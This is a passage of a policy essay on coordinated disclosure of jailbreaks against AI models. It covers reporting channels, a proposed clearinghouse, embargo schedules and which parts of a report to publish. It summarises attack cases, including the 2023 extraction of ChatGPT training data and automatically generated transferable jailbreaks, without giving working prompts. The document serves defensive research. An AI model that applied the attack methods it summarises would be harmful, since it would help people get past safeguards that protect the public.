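| Accept anonymous reports | 3 of 12 |
| Offer a route to public disclosure | 9 of 12 |
| Have a process for sharing reports with others | 8 of 12 |
| Number of fields in the form | From 7 to 53 |

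Some of the eight systems with a sharing process are run by developers, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A finder of a flaw that affects several companies has usually had to fill in a separate form for each. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to, although recipients consider this essential for deciding what to handle first.

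FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. A finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The system then writes a standard report that other software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models involved. The finder can download the report and send it personally, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases. By default, FLARE-AI stores no reports on its servers.

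Reports for CERT/CC go into its case system. Specialists at CERT/CC and in a related AI incident team review them and, if they think it is warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, who advised the project, notes that a finder may notice a problem in one model without checking whether others share it. CERT/CC can check the other models, which may be more valuable than reducing the finder's paperwork.

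The ease of sending reports is also a risk, because a finder could send a dangerous jailbreak to dozens of organisations that have never agreed on a publication date. The finder can request an embargo in the report, but recipients need not accept it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacks proper access controls, and that collections of unpatched flaws attract attackers. For a severe jailbreak, it seems safer to send the report only to CERT/CC and the most obviously affected developer, and to let CERT/CC decide who else needs it.

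Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier. They haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a permanent organisation that would handle jailbreaks roughly as CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities, but with more functions. It would accept reports from users and outside researchers all year round, verify their identities, and bind them to limited confidentiality terms. Identity checks might keep out people who want to learn other finders' methods, but they would also deter someone who fears retaliation. That person could still report to FLARE-AI or CERT/CC, which both accept anonymous reports.

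The clearinghouse would grade every jailbreak against one rubric, and outside specialists would check whether dangerous answers were correct. The leading developers would help write the rubric but would no longer grade reports about their own models.

The clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. This would avoid the uneven notice in CERT/CC's April 2025 case. It would also help developers share countermeasures, for example by hosting data for training classifiers. This data would also be useful to attackers, so the clearinghouse would need security comparable to the developers' own.

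After the embargo, it would help finders publish with credit and pay them a bounty from the developers' contributions. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. These statistics could put pressure on slow developers without revealing any method. But a developer with poor results might stop contributing, so the funding should probably be fixed for several years or come partly from elsewhere.

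The US government is setting up its own clearinghouse, and Carnegie Mellon University expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to be part of it. A government body would have steadier funding and access to secret information about threats, but foreign developers may trust it less, especially after the way the US government handled the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### Objections to sharing jailbreaks

Developers may not want rivals to know about their weaknesses. A coordinator can reduce this problem by sending each company the attack method to test on its own model, without revealing who else is vulnerable. Rivals already find flaws in each other's models. Cattell and colleagues mention that Google researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI in 2023 and published it after 90 days. If OpenAI could accept that, it could probably accept a warning from a neutral coordinator.

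In software, the slowest vendor can delay everyone else, because one vendor's patch can reveal the flaw in another's product. Developers of hosted models needn't wait for each other's fixes, and a slow one can delay publication only if the coordinator allows it. The coordinator can prevent such a delay by setting a publication date at the start, provided that every developer gets the report at about the same time. Otherwise the coordinator has to choose between giving a company that was told late only 17 days and delaying publication for everyone.

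Makers of open-weight models can't repair the copies in circulation, but there is still reason to tell them about a jailbreak, because many also run hosted services where they can block it. Other companies that host the model could block it too, but there may be hundreds of them, and telling them all would nearly amount to publishing the method. The coordinator could send most of them a ready-made classifier instead of a description of the jailbreak. Linux distributions similarly need the patch for a flaw more than they need to know how the finder discovered it.

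Deciding whom to trust is harder with the most dangerous findings. A report on a biological jailbreak may contain both a method for getting past the safeguards and the harmful answer it produced. Developers need the method, but few of their staff need the answer. FLARE-AI's treatment of child sexual abuse material suggests a way to separate the two. It does not accept such material and refers the user to specialised authorities. Some of the experts consulted also wanted users to be able to file a second, sanitised report that only flags the affected model. For weapons, a small group of cleared specialists could examine the harmful answers, while developers received only the method and a severity grade.

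Governments are difficult recipients because their agencies want the information for different purposes. Safety institutes can test a fix and judge how much harm a jailbreak could do. An intelligence agency might want to use the jailbreak itself and so have a reason to want a slow fix. Finders and coordinators should therefore send reports to a named safety body with published rules on who else may see them.

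A coordinator must also decide which countries' companies to include. CERT/CC told DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI about the two jailbreaks on the same day, which made sense for a low-severity problem that affected all of them. If a jailbreak helped people make biological weapons, an American coordinator might hesitate to send the details to a Chinese company, or might not be allowed to. But DeepSeek's model could give the same help to an attacker anywhere, so leaving the company out would also endanger Americans. Sharing a countermeasure without the full method might again work as a compromise.

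### What the law requires developers to report

Developers' legal duties to report mostly begin after something has gone wrong. The two main laws on frontier models are both about incidents, though they use different definitions.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
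| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and their developers report to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where members of the public can also report incidents.

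A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm is not an incident under either law. Longpre and colleagues similarly define an incident as an event that has already happened and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to one. SB 53's threshold is particularly high, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A developer might not have to report a jailbreak used in a smaller attack.

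The European code may still lead companies to tell the AI Office about some unexploited jailbreaks. Signatories must send the office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it when they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well undermine an explanation that relied on classifiers. But the developer itself would decide whether it did, and the update would go to a regulator, not to other developers with the same weakness.

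Software law isn't much stricter here. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. It doesn't require them to report every flaw that researchers tell them about privately.

There is a good case for the law to go somewhat further with AI, by requiring a developer that confirms a severe universal jailbreak to tell a coordinator within a few days if the method is likely to work on other companies' models. Without such a duty, a developer has little commercial reason to help its competitors, and people outside these companies bear the risk. The main objection is that a developer could avoid the duty by never confirming the jailbreak. A deadline for assessing each report would make that harder, and finders would also need to be free to go to the coordinator themselves.

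## What to publish when the embargo ends

After the embargo ends, a finder can publish some of what she knows about a jailbreak and keep the rest secret. Byrden (2004) noted in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, a mailing-list comment about software, that people who favour disclosure don't want to release every detail. Choosing which details to publish matters more for a jailbreak than for most software flaws, because the prompt may be a complete attack and the model's answer may be dangerous by itself.

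### The four parts of a report

| Part | Who gains if it is public | Does a fix end the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: a weakness exists in a named model | Customers, regulators and other testers | It usually poses little danger even before a fix |
| Description: the general kind of technique | Researchers, other developers and companies that build on the model | Partly, but attackers can adapt the technique |
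| Prompts: the text that works | People who want to test the fix, and attackers | Partly, but variants may work, as may the same text on other models |
| Outputs: the harmful answers | Almost nobody except attackers | No |

The easiest decision is to withhold the model's harmful outputs. Working instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak, because a reader can follow them without the model. Only the specialists who grade the jailbreak need to see them.

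Prompts lose much of their value once the developer retrains its classifiers, but altered versions may still get through and other models may have the same weakness.

The description is the hardest part to judge, since it may let a skilled person rebuild the prompts. The finder could test this before publishing by asking a capable team that hasn't seen the prompts to rebuild them from the draft description within a fixed number of hours. If the team succeeds, the description is too detailed.

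Some researchers already separate these parts. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, explains how the attacks work but leaves out harmful prompts, outputs and code. It argues that an overview helps defenders more than attackers, who can already find the attacks in the original papers. Some of those papers release their code and others withhold it, and the survey calls for a more uniform norm.

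### Who still needs the details?

In software, the main argument for publishing details is that users need to know what to install and how urgently. Project Zero adds that defenders use the details to check whether a patch works and to protect themselves until they can install it.

Even in software, people disagree about whether to publish exploit code. Hernan, of CERT/CC, said in NewsFactor's *Full Disclosure* that publishing it goes beyond what is necessary to secure a system, because administrators have better ways to find out whether they are vulnerable. Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code, arguing that it helps administrators decide which patches to install first and that attackers can rarely use it as it stands. The second argument is weaker for jailbreak prompts, which attackers can often use unchanged.

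Most of this argument doesn't apply to users of a hosted model, because they have nothing to install. It still applies to companies that build products on someone else's model, because they can filter what their own users send. To do that, they need a way to recognise the attack, which is not the same as a working prompt.

Other reasons for publishing remain, and most of them require less than the full report.

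Accountability mainly requires publishing the notice, with the dates of the report and the fix. A developer that expects these dates to become public has a reason to hurry, though it is less certain how strong that reason is. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a sceptical paper from 2004, found no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors produce more secure software. The later study by Arora and colleagues found a narrower effect, that vendors patched faster after publication.

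Buyers and regulators want to know how serious a model's jailbreaks have been, how quickly the developer responded and whether the fixes held, and they don't need the prompts for that. They can't currently find this information for OpenAI's models in the CVE catalogue, because OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks. A count of reported jailbreaks would mislead them, since a developer that pays for reports will receive more than one that ignores them. Severity and time to fix are harder to distort, although a developer that grades itself could still distort them.

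Checking a fix requires the prompts, but only the people doing the checking need them. Research usually requires the description, though other researchers may want the prompts to repeat an experiment. The finder can share the prompts privately with both groups, but somebody has to choose the recipients and may leave out an outsider who would have noticed a bad fix.

### What happened after two papers in 2023

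On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT responded strangely to a certain kind of prompt. By the end of the month, he and his colleagues had worked out that it was printing text memorised from its training data, which sometimes included real people's contact details. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it 90 days later, on 28 November, according to their blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. Their attack got past training that normally kept the model from revealing such text, and they recovered more than ten thousand examples with about $200 of queries.

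*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) mentions that several other researchers independently discovered the method in early August, and links to a public post about it. Those researchers didn't realise that the text it produced came from the training data. The method was therefore public before OpenAI received the report, and the embargo kept secret only that it could extract training data.

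Nasr and colleagues thought it was safe to publish after 90 days. They wanted to warn companies against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards.

Reporters at 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT after publication, and the model refused (*Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*). But a journalist writing in The Decoder reported that they still got results from a version of the model on Microsoft's cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). This kind of patch gap can arise when more than one company runs a hosted model.

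OpenAI's fix was also incomplete. It blocked the simplest form of the prompt, but engineers at Dropbox found that a slightly different form still extracted training data from GPT-3.5, and from GPT-4 as well. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* says that they reported this in January 2024 and that OpenAI confirmed the problem, repaired it and let them publish. Nasr and his colleagues had warned in their blog post that filtering one kind of prompt stops that exploit, but the model has still memorised the data and other exploits may reach it.

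This is good evidence that publication helps outsiders catch a weak fix. Dropbox looked because it was reviewing the security of its applications, and nobody had to choose it as a trusted tester. An attacker could have made the same discovery in the weeks between the paper and Dropbox's report. That risk seems acceptable for a leak of mostly public web text, but it would be much harder to accept for a jailbreak that helped people make weapons.

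The other paper, Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, appeared in July 2023. It presented an automatic way of generating jailbreaks, and those generated on open models often worked on closed ones too. Zou and his colleagues told the companies hosting the closed models about the attack before publishing, although they don't say in the ethics section how long before. They then released the method in full, with code and some example prompts.

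"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" argued for publishing its jailbreak technique because it was easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared, and any dedicated team could have discovered it. Handwritten jailbreaks were also circulating widely, so the paper argued that one more method would add little harm. Publication was also meant to help people understand the problem before AI systems began acting on their own. The paper said its examples would probably stop working, but that it was unclear whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

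*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary of the work, credits it with starting a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaks and defences. Publication probably did benefit research, though nobody can tell how much of this research would have followed from a paper without code. The argument about harm depended on what models could do in 2023, and Zou and his colleagues expected the risks to grow. In 2026, a new jailbreak of a well-defended model may give an attacker help that is not available elsewhere.

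*ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) advises researchers to notify the developer, wait a fixed period (commonly 30 to 90 days), and then release the details. Association for Computational Linguistics conferences have required this kind of disclosure since April 2025.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to reconcile two pieces of advice. Many computer scientists hold that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which depends on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases:

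| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Publication is clearly right in the open-source case, and secrecy is clearly right in the military case. Information sharing is for knowledge that is valuable to both attackers and defenders, such as a warning that banks pass to each other but not to the public. In the public domain case, publication makes little difference to security.

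A common jailbreak that the developer has already blocked falls in the top row, because attackers could find the method themselves and the description may help researchers and other developers. A rare jailbreak that unlocks weapons knowledge looks like the military case if it affects only one model, because publication would help attackers a lot and the only organisation that can repair the model already has the report. If it also works on other companies' models, it becomes a case for information sharing, and the finder should warn those companies privately.

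Swire also explains why secrecy often works less well for computers than for armies. A hidden defence is most useful against the first attack, before the enemy has learned about it. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a popular program again and again, so they soon learn what the defender was hiding. They can do much the same with a hosted model, although account bans make each attempt harder.

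He concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many separate users, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a defence. These conditions generally hold for software on home computers, but not for a hosted model, because its developer can change the safeguards for everyone.

So Swire's analysis gives reasons both to publish jailbreaks of hosted models and to keep them secret. Attackers can probe these models as they probe software, which makes secrecy less effective, but the defence has a central command, as an army does, which weakens the case for publishing. Which consideration is stronger probably depends on the jailbreak, with secrecy worth more for those that are harder to find.

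It is hard for a finder to know whether attackers already have a method. A comment on Shostack + Friends Blog about a draft of Swire's article distinguishes three markets for information about flaws: public, restricted to official sharing, and underground. A jailbreak that doesn't appear on public forums may still be for sale underground. This possibility is a reason to warn developers quickly, but a weak reason to publish the prompts, since most potential attackers probably don't buy from that market.

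According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates the security reasons for secrecy from the competitive ones in a follow-up article. This distinction helps in judging what developers ask finders to withhold. Withholding a working prompt protects the public as well as the company, but hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed after it has been fixed mostly protects sales.

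### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about software norms

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied whether publishing AI research helps people misuse AI more than it helps others prevent misuse. They noticed that AI researchers were borrowing ideas and conclusions from the old debate about software flaws, where disclosure often favours defence. They argue that nobody should assume the same for AI research, and that the field should also learn from other areas of science.

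Shevlane and Dafoe consider how much attackers and defenders each gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the research but not to produce it. Defenders gain if publication leads to an adequate defence and people adopt it. A software vendor can often write an effective patch and send it to every user, but some misuses of AI have no such remedy. For example, no update can make people immune to convincing fake videos.

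Their paper is about AI research in general, and it predates ChatGPT. A jailbreak is more like a software flaw than most research is, because it affects a particular product that its developer can at least partly repair. But the Goldilocks zone is useful here, because its size differs for each part of a jailbreak report. Almost anyone can copy and paste a prompt, so publishing one helps nearly every attacker who couldn't have found it. A general description helps only people with some skill at jailbreaking. Using harmful outputs requires no skill with models, though making a weapon from them may still take a laboratory and training.

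A rough formula combines these ideas. The extra harm from publishing is about

(1 − k) · s · D

Here k is the share of potential attackers who would have the method anyway, s is the chance that it still works after the fix, and D is the damage if every attacker had a method that always worked. Suppose s is one in sixteen, roughly the share of working altered prompts that survived retraining in the tests by Peng and colleagues. The extra harm is about 0.6% of D for a common jailbreak with k = 0.9, and about 6% of D, ten times as much, for a rare one with k = 0.01. The rare jailbreak may also have a far higher D. If its D were a thousand times higher, publishing it would cause about ten thousand times as much extra harm. For harmful outputs, s stays at 1 whatever the developer does.

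The values of k are invented, but the formula shows why one rule for all jailbreaks would work badly. The formula leaves out the benefits of publication, which don't grow in the same way. Researchers may learn somewhat more from a rare jailbreak than from a common one, but surely not ten thousand times more.

### Publishing at once

The best argument for immediate publication is that a hosted model's developer can respond within hours, and a public jailbreak is the fastest way to make it respond. A private report lets the developer delay, dispute the severity or ignore the report, as xAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's. If the jailbreak is common, attackers already have it, and the embargo mainly keeps the public from learning about it. Immediate publication also requires no negotiation, and no company can buy the finder's silence.

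This argument works best for common jailbreaks that do little damage. Even then, a private report gives a willing developer the same chance to act, without revealing the method to people who would never have looked for it. Attacks also tend to start soon after publication. A study by Browne and colleagues, cited in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found that the total number of exploits of a software flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. If jailbreaks followed the same pattern and the developer took four days to release a fix, a fifth of the attacks in the first 100 days would come before it. Delaying publication by a week or two avoids most of this harm, with very little loss to the public.

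The argument is stronger when a developer has no working channel or treats finders badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some finders will then publish anyway, to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix. They point to a researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products, and blame vendors that make legal threats or break promises. A fixed date for a public notice gives a frustrated finder another way to apply pressure, and the notice does not have to contain anything an attacker could use.

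### Never publishing

The best argument for permanent secrecy is that a finder can always publish later but can never take a publication back. When a jailbreak is fixed, nobody knows whether variants still work, which other models are vulnerable or what next year's models could do if jailbroken with the same method. Users lose little by waiting. If there is even a small chance that a jailbreak would help someone kill thousands of people, it is hard to name a research benefit that would justify publishing it.

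This argument seems right for the prompts and outputs of a severe jailbreak. It doesn't justify keeping everything else secret, because the facts in a notice help an attacker very little.

Total secrecy can also make leaks more likely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious finder might sell it on a black market. Public credit is part of what an honest finder hopes for, and a description of the work, or even a notice with her name, can provide some.

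### Announcing a jailbreak without revealing it

Project Zero began a trial of early public notices on 29 July 2025. Willis, who announced the trial for Project Zero, called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Each notice lists the vendor, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline.

The trial's main purpose was to warn companies that build on other vendors' code. Willis admitted that notices might bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose code no other company builds on. With most hosted AI models, fewer downstream companies need to install anything, so this purpose applies less to them. But the notices have another effect that would be just as useful for AI.

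On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed 44 reported flaws that were still within their deadlines, 33 of them in Apple products. It also listed six that had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two had been awaiting a fix since 17 March. Readers can see from this list which vendor is late without any technical knowledge. An AI developer would probably find a similar list of jailbreaks just as uncomfortable.

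Project Zero thinks that announcing a flaw gives attackers nothing of practical use, because all complex software has flaws. Much the same is true of most AI models, but attackers may not know whether a search for a universal jailbreak will succeed against the best-defended ones, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A notice that somebody has found one shows them that the search is worth the expense. A severe jailbreak of such a model therefore justifies delaying the notice until the developer has had time to respond.

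A finder can also prove when she made a discovery without revealing it, by publishing a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the text can calculate the string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find a different text that gives the same string. The procedure is simple:

1. The finder writes her report, m, and generates a long random string, r.
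2. She calculates the hash of the two together, H(r, m), and posts it publicly.
3. Later she reveals r and m. Anyone can calculate the hash again and confirm that she had exactly this report on the day she posted it.

The random string is important because jailbreak prompts can be short. Without it, an attacker with a good idea of the prompt could hash guesses until one matched.

A hash can settle an argument about who found a jailbreak first, but it doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked. The developer may have changed the model since, and the finder could have invented the model's answers. She could also post dozens of hashes for untested ideas and later reveal only the successful one. To prevent this, the developer or a coordinator would have to test the jailbreak when it receives the report and record the result.

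It would also be sensible to hash each part of the report separately, with its own random string. The finder could then reveal the description and prove its date while keeping the prompts secret. Even if the prompts never become public, she can show them to a regulator or a court, which can check them against their hash.

### 0DIN's list of jailbreaks

Mozilla's 0DIN has one of the few public lists of jailbreaks. Its October 2026 terms separate flaws in applications from flaws in models. For an application flaw, 0DIN gives a responsive vendor up to 120 days before publication. If 0DIN can't reach the vendor after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

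Unlike Project Zero, which publishes on a fixed date, 0DIN sets no deadline for publishing flaws in models, including jailbreaks. It publishes a flaw only when it decides, in its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer has a material effect on mainstream models. A finder who accepts payment must keep the details confidential until then.

In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* showed 92 entries to the public and kept 767 hidden, so about 11% were visible. Many of the hidden reports may be recent. But a low share would also be expected if reports stay hidden until every mainstream model is fixed, since jailbreaks are so hard to fix completely.

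0DIN also has a commercial reason to delay publication. It sells customers access to the hidden entries, advertising "hundreds of days" of early access, and an entry stops being exclusive once everyone can read it. Customers may use this access to protect their own products, but each of them could also leak an entry. A finder might reasonably want somebody without a commercial interest in delay to decide when a flaw counts as mitigated.

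0DIN's public entries are close to the description level. Each gives the general technique in a sentence, along with the severity and the kind of safeguard affected. The sample entry also includes signatures for detecting the attack, which companies that build on a model could use in their own filters. This is a good format for common jailbreaks. The ten entries at the top of the August list were all low severity, so we can't tell much from them about how 0DIN would describe a dangerous one.

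Bounty prices suggest that many jailbreaks are common. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails, and for several models it doesn't accept or pay for jailbreaks that produce information about illegal drugs. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology. Prices also reflect how much damage a jailbreak could do, but a finder could still treat a high price as a warning when deciding what to publish.

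### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is a hypothetical policy for two jailbreaks, one common and one severe. The common one gets a hosted model to produce mildly harmful material and costs about $60 to find. The severe one is a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons. It took an expert months to find and also works on two other companies' models.

| Day | Common jailbreak | Severe jailbreak |
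|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder reports it to the developer and posts hashes | She reports it to the developer and a coordinator, and gives the coordinator the hashes |
| 3 | | The coordinator has warned the other two developers and a government safety body |
| 7 | She publishes a notice with the model, the date of the report and the deadline | No public notice yet |
| 14 | She retests the fix and publishes the description and the results | She and a second team retest the fixes |
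| 30 | She publishes the prompts if the fix held | The coordinator publishes a notice with the models, the severity, the dates and whether the fixes held |
| 60 | She publishes the prompts even if the fix failed | The teams retest again, and the coordinator updates the notice |
| 90 | | The coordinator publishes a description if the fixes held and a fresh team could not rebuild the prompts from it |
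| Never | Harmful outputs | Prompts and harmful outputs |

The finder of the common jailbreak can threaten to publish working prompts on day 60, because attackers could get nearly the same help for $60. She would use harmless examples where possible. Making that threat with the severe jailbreak would be reckless, so the pressure on the developers comes from the notice on day 30. If a fix has failed by then, customers and governments learn that the model still has a serious weakness, and the developer may have to restrict access until it has a better fix. The notice might encourage some attackers to search for the weakness, but without a fixed date the developer could keep everyone else uninformed for as long as the weakness lasted.

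A failed fix should also start a new, shorter deadline. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* normally gives software vendors 120 days, but only 30, 60 or 90 if an earlier patch was faulty, depending on the severity, how much the patch helped and whether attacks are likely. The schedule gives the developer affected by the common jailbreak another 46 days after the failed retest, which is generous for a company that can retrain a classifier in a day.

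Some jailbreaks are both easy to find and dangerous, as the universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 may have been. For these, the notice should come as early as for a common jailbreak, because attackers can find them without the hint and the public has more reason to know. The prompts and outputs should still stay secret, since even a little extra effort may stop the least determined attackers.
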